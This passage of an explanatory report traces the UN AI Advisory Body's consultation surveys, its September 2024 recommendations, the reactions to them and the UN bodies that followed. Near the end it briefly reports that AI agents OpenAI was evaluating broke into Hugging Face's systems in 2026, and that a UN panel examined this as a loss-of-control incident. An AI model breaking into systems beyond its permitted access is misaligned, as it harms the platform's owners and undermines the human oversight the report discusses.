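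The members described the respondents as a "strong, balanced global sample". The sample was balanced in that its WEOG and non-WEOG halves were almost equal in size and had similar shares of men and women, which makes them easier to compare. But it was not a random sample of AI experts, and no one has a complete list of AI experts from which to draw one. People who were already in the UN's networks, or knew someone who was, were more likely to be invited, and the more worried among them may have been more willing to reply. OSET did not say how many people it invited, so outsiders cannot calculate a response rate. The survey is good evidence that concern was common in these circles in May 2024, weaker evidence about AI experts in general, and no evidence of what the public thought.

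### The opportunity scan

The second survey, the opportunity scan, ran from 9 to 21 August. OSET invited over 1,000 people through the same networks, with help from the ITU and the UN's trade and development agency. It received 121 replies from 38 countries, a response rate of at most 12 per cent. Of the respondents, 48 per cent were WEOG nationals and 61 per cent were men.

OSET asked only about positive effects, so the results cannot show whether any respondents thought AI would do more harm than good. The two surveys also cannot be used to weigh AI's risks against its benefits, because their questions and respondents differed.

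The answers were fairly cautious. OSET asked when AI was likely (at least a 50 per cent chance) to have a major positive impact, and the table shows how many people expected this within three years. Only the 78 people who said they knew about lower-income countries were asked about them.

| Area | High and upper-middle-income countries | Lower-middle and low-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific discovery | about 70% | 28% |
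| Economic activity | about 50% | 32% |
| Sustainable Development Goals | 46% | 21% |

The wording seems to have affected the answers. In another question, OSET asked how much AI would contribute over three years, without mentioning a 50 per cent chance, and a smaller share of respondents expected major effects on science and the economy.

Respondents were most hopeful about health and education and least hopeful about gender equality and inequality, where about two in three expected AI to bring no improvement. The final report is more optimistic, and in it the members wrote that their consultations had made AI's "substantial potential" to speed up progress on the Goals "evident".

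People who knew about lower-income countries also rated 13 barriers to those countries benefiting from AI. Poor infrastructure, such as weak communications networks, came first, closely followed by lack of access to computing power. A lack of international governance and standards, the problem that Guterres had convened the Advisory Body to address, came last, behind barriers such as a shortage of trained people. About two in three respondents still called it important or very important.

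The opportunity scan closed ten days before the final report was due and 29 days before it came out. The members had already held their last in-person meeting, in Singapore on 28 and 29 May. ITU's *AI Governance Day* summarizes the update that co-chair Carme Artigas gave from Singapore. Her six conclusions, which included reliable scientific information for policymakers, regular dialogue between existing initiatives and a coordinating mechanism, closely match the recommendations published in September. The scan could therefore supply charts and supporting evidence, but it probably came too late to change the main proposals. The Pulse Check had closed only three days before the Singapore meeting, but its results were available while the members were writing.

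### How many people took part

The published totals vary, even within a single document.

| Source | Meetings | Deep dives | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITU, reporting Artigas in May 2024 | more than 40 | some 20 | more than 1,000 |
| UN AI Advisory Body, text of the final report | more than 40 | 18 | no overall total |
| UN AI Advisory Body, annexes to the final report | 47 | 19 | no overall total |
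| UN AI Advisory Body, timeline in the draft slides | more than 50 | 18 | more than 2,000 |
| UN AI Advisory Body, summary in the draft slides | more than 40 | 16 | more than 2,000 |

The figures for meetings are fairly easy to reconcile. The annex lists 47 entries, which fits "more than 40". Some entries cover several days, including a four-day visit to China, so counting each discussion separately could easily give a total above 50. The annex is the best source for the deep dives because it dates every session.

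The total of 2,000 people is an estimate. The deep dives, written submissions and surveys add up to about 1,200, but this counts some people more than once because OSET sent both surveys to deep-dive participants. To reach 2,000, the 47 meetings would have had to add at least 800 people, an average of at least 17 each. That is plausible because several were large conferences, but the Advisory Body did not say whether it counted audience members as participants.

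## The final report of September 2024 and what followed

The UN AI Advisory Body summarised participants' views on the five guiding principles in Box 7, a single page of its final report. The members wrote that principle 5, which ties AI governance to the UN Charter and human rights law, had the strongest support in every sector, but they did not say how they had measured support. Principle 5 was probably the easiest of the five to endorse because it rests on commitments that states have already made.

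The box also reports demands for practical guidance, for ways to hold powerful companies and other actors responsible, and for data governance. It attributes many of these demands to particular sectors.

| Sector | Practical guidance and accountability | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | A clear idea of what the public interest is, with public participation and oversight | International guidelines that prioritise privacy, data protection and equitable use |
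| Companies | Clear policies that build on existing regulation and keep markets competitive; fewer barriers to access | Data rules that complement AI rules, and comprehensive privacy laws |
| Academics | Better engagement with stakeholders | Treating data governance as a short-term priority |
| International organisations and civil society | Governance that can respond quickly; some wanted a new body with "muscle and teeth" | Protection for consumers, and non-exclusive access to training data so that developers can compete |

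The first row is the most valuable because no government appears to have published a response, but that also means outsiders can't check it. The other rows are broadly consistent with the published submissions. The box doesn't show where submissions disagreed. For example, IT for Change and DTH-Lab wanted opposite things on weighing rights against benefits.

The members kept the order and headings of the principles, despite requests from Derechos Digitales to put human rights first and from Saad's group to reword principle 1. They wrote instead that human rights applied to all seven of their recommendations, although only three mention rights. They did give the UN's human rights office a part in work on standards; David Kaye had criticised its absence from the interim report.

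### From seven functions to seven recommendations

Both reports have a list of seven, but the lists do not pair off. In the final report, the members matched their recommendations to three gaps: countries that existing initiatives leave out, initiatives that do not work together, and commitments that nobody carries out. They did not match them to the interim report's functions. Comparing the tasks on each list gives roughly this result:

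| Function in the interim report | Closest recommendation | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Assess AI's direction and effects | 1. International scientific panel | A yearly report, where the interim report had suggested one every six months, plus quarterly digests on AI and development and special reports on new risks |
| 2. Make governance efforts compatible | 2. Policy dialogue, twice a year | Governments compare practices; the global framework endorsed at the UN disappears |
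| 3. Align standards and safety frameworks | 3. AI standards exchange | The exchange keeps a register of standards and looks for gaps; the UN writes no standards of its own |
| 4. Help people develop and use AI | 4. Capacity development network; 6. Global AI data framework | Training and data-sharing agreements remain; arrangements for liability and disputes disappear |
| 5. Collaborate on talent, computing power and data | 4. Capacity development network; 5. Global fund for AI; 6. Global AI data framework | The proposals become much more detailed |
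| 6. Monitor risks and respond to emergencies | Parts of 1 and 2 | Governments can report serious incidents voluntarily; the emergency capacity and "off-switches" disappear |
| 7. Secure compliance and accountability | None | The members leave this to a possible future agency |

Recommendation 7, a small AI office in the UN Secretariat, would support the other six recommendations. Its closest precedent is the "new organizational structure" for coordination and supervision that the UN AI Advisory Body had put under principle 4, but the office would coordinate without supervising anyone.

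The final report mostly kept the softer functions in some form and mostly dropped the two hardest, enforcement and emergency response. This was partly because the members had expected those two to take more than three years to set up, and in the final report they concentrated on what the UN could realistically achieve within one year.

### Data

The members linked several changes to feedback, and the evidence for that link is strongest for the data framework. None of the interim report's 15 narrower tasks dealt with data governance, although one of its five principles did. According to the members, commenters largely agreed with the seven functions but asked for more to put that principle into practice. Commenters also thought the interim report had not properly explained how companies' collection of training data, and their secrecy about it, threaten people's rights and concentrate economic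 power. Others pointed out that many proposals for sharing data had produced few results.

In response, Recommendation 6 proposed a framework for training data. A body such as the UN Commission on International Trade Law, which drafts model laws on commerce, would start a process to agree on definitions and principles. The process would also produce standards for tracing where data came from and ways of exchanging it, such as data trusts, in which people pool their data and trustees control access on terms the owners set. The results could be model contracts and technical arrangements, with no binding law. The framework would not create any new data rights.

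That is less than IT for Change had wanted on communities' control of their data, and less than Derechos Digitales had wanted on consent. Data trusts are closer to the cooperatives that Kiden and colleagues had suggested.

The consultation probably helped data get its own recommendation in the final report, but the Advisory Body's members could have found most of the recommendation's contents elsewhere. Governments were discussing data governance in the Global Digital Compact talks during the same months, and the interim report had already called for data commons.

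### Existing initiatives

Commenters also asked for a more detailed survey of efforts to govern AI and of the gaps between them. For the final report, the Advisory Body's members compared seven initiatives outside the UN and recorded which countries had joined each one. The G7 countries had joined all seven, and 118 countries had joined none.

The members also listed 27 instruments from within the UN system that might apply to AI, 23 of them binding, and another 29 documents specifically about AI, none of them binding. This material came from a survey of 57 UN entities in February 2024, while the form for written comments was still open, so the UN was collecting some of it before the members could have read most of the feedback.

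The survey only partly meets the request. It shows who belongs to each initiative but has little information on whether any of them has changed what companies or governments do.

GPD and ECNL (2024), the organisations behind the study by Canales, McDonald and Barber, had also complained that the interim report listed institutions as models without analysing how well they worked or how they affected human rights. The final report draws four lessons from these institutions. For example, the members noted that the International Civil Aviation Organization's standards work because countries can deny market access to those who ignore them. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, relies on reputation and has no treaty behind it. The members analysed how the institutions work, but not how they affect human rights.

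### Capacity-building

Many of those consulted wanted detailed strategies for pooling the world's resources so that poorer countries could use and develop AI. The members proposed a network of training centres, ideally with at least one or two in each region, that would give researchers and public officials access to expertise, computing power and data. They also proposed a global fund, which might pay for shared computers on which developers could train small and medium-sized models, such as one that advises farmers in their own language. They aimed to "put a floor under the AI divide" and did not promise anyone the most advanced computing power, which even rich countries struggle to get.

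The members estimated that this would take $350 million to $1 billion a year, including in-kind contributions. That is ambitious by the standards of comparable UN funds. The Joint SDG Fund, which pays for work on the UN's development goals, raised $57.7 million in 2023. The members were counting on companies to contribute to the new fund, but companies had given the Joint SDG Fund $83,155 since 2017 and nothing in 2023. The members also left much of the new fund's design to the future AI office, so the request for detailed strategies was only partly met.

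Of the changes linked to feedback, this one needed it least. Function 5 of the interim report already covered shared computing power, data and talent, and the report had also included the "distributed-CERN". In July 2024, the UN General Assembly passed its second resolution on AI that year, this time on building AI capacity, which showed that governments would support such work, at least in principle.

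### The decision against an agency

The terms of reference had invited the members to consider a new international agency. The members decided not to recommend one for the time being, citing two reasons from the consultations. According to the feedback, monitoring, verification and enforcement would first require treaty obligations, and nobody had yet made the case for such powers over AI. The members also found that Member States had little appetite for an "expensive new organization".

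The second reason is more convincing, because only governments could create an agency and pay for it. The published submissions do not show a consensus against one. The Consumer Technology Association and WITSA opposed any new supervisor, but APC thought a dedicated UN body could be valuable, and Apollo designed one. The members did not say who, or how many people, had argued that treaties must come first.

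That argument also doesn't explain why none of the seven recommendations calls for negotiations. If enforcement needs a treaty, the natural next step would be to start negotiating one, and function 7 had included negotiating norms. The closest is a footnote suggesting that people at the policy dialogue could debate tougher measures, such as a ban on developing AI systems that nobody can control.

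Pressures other than the consultations also favoured this decision. Under their terms of reference, the members were to avoid duplicating existing forums. In UN-published remarks on the interim report, Guterres said "we are not asking to be the leaders" of a global system and that governance should be "networked". The final report proposes "a networked institutional approach". The members could have reached the same decision without reading any submissions, though the consultations may have made it easier to defend.

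To those who wanted more, the members replied that their calculation would change if the risks became more serious. They named possible thresholds for considering an agency:

- the prospect that someone will develop AI systems that people cannot control or contain
- the use of systems that nobody can trace back to a person, company or state
- signs of "superintelligence", which they said was absent from the AI systems of the time

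An agency might then monitor dangerous systems, investigate incidents, verify that states met their obligations and coordinate emergency responses. Until then, the scientific panel could keep watch.

These thresholds are too vague to trigger anything by themselves. The members did not define superintelligence or say how likely an uncontrollable system would have to be. The decision to act would lie with Member States, whose reluctance was a main reason the members did not propose an agency. The members also acknowledged that AI moves so fast that "waiting for a threat to emerge" could mean responding too late.

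### What the members left out

That warning is close to the precautionary principle, which Saad's group, DTH-Lab and APC had all supported. The members did not adopt the principle. A footnote includes it among the principles of environmental law, in a long list of existing international norms. They also did not accept the request to say that many experts expect an existential threat. They mentioned meeting people who feared extinction, said they did not know what the future would bring, and focused on the near term.

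The report went slightly further on competition policy. Box 7 records that many organisations wanted fair competition. The members described this as a matter for national and regional authorities, but suggested a workshop on using competition law against concentrated power in technology.

Apollo had proposed an incident database, but the final report only has governments tell each other about serious incidents voluntarily. It also recommends an office that the Advisory Body's members described as "light" and "agile", although some people had asked for a body with "muscle and teeth".

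### Reactions

Global Partners Digital (GPD), a human rights organisation that had worked with the members throughout the process, published *The Final Report of HLAB-AI* (2024) eleven days after the final report came out. GPD welcomed some of the proposals but compared the whole to a "plug-in", less ambitious than the interim report had promised. GPD thought the members had abandoned "form follows function" by looking for gaps in the existing patchwork and proposing something to fill each one, rather than working out what global governance required and planning how to get there.

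GPD particularly regretted the loss of emphasis on functions 2 and 3, which concerned common norms and standards. Comparing the two reports supports this criticism for function 2, where a dialogue replaced a global framework. The loss is less clear for function 3, because the standards exchange would serve some of the same purposes. GPD also wanted the UN to set up risk monitoring and common standards before helping more countries gain access to AI, but the members went into the most detail on access.

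GPD also worried that a single office, probably in New York, would run most of the new processes. Civil society groups currently have many ways to take part in digital policy because the work is spread over many UN bodies and forums, and a central office could be more closed. This worry is hard to reconcile with the complaint about ambition, since a stronger UN role would probably need a stronger centre. GPD proposed building on the UN's existing expertise and human rights bodies.

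The response from industry was more favourable, though few technology companies would have minded a weak plan for enforcement. The British trade association techUK called the final report a "landmark document" in an article that is mainly a summary.

In its online directory of AI policies, the OECD credits the recommendations with giving "inspiration" to the governments that adopted the Global Digital Compact. Governments adopted the Compact on 22 September 2024, after months of negotiation and only three days after the final report came out, so the published report can hardly have shaped the text. But the Advisory Body's members had briefed governments several times that spring, so either group could have influenced the other.

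### From recommendations to UN bodies

In the Compact, governments agreed to create a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI governance, the first two recommendations. They asked Guterres for voluntary ways to finance AI capacity-building that took the proposed fund into account, and asked an existing UN commission to set up a working group on data governance. But they did not create the fund or the data framework that the members had recommended. The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which replaced OSET in January 2025, partly matches the proposed AI office but also covers other technologies.

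Governments took another eleven months to agree on how the panel and the dialogue would work, and the General Assembly established both in a resolution of 26 August 2025. The panel has 40 members, within the range of 30 to 50 that the Advisory Body had suggested, and first met on 3 March 2026. Tony Oweke, who had negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argued in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the panel would have to be politically acceptable to governments without letting them influence its science. The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel warned that by the time the evidence on AI is clear, it may be too late to act on it. The panel presented the report in Geneva on 6 July, at the opening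 of the dialogue's first session, which Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026) described as a two-day meeting of governments, companies, academics and civil society.

In September 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI took up a question close to the first of the Advisory Body's thresholds. That summer, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) concluded that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people could reliably control more capable agents, though it did not predict a severe loss of control. On 23 November, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, Guterres called on Member States to begin discussing a multilateral framework for managing AI's risks, according to allAfrica's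 *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). He leaves office at the end of December, so it will be up to his successor to pursue those talks.
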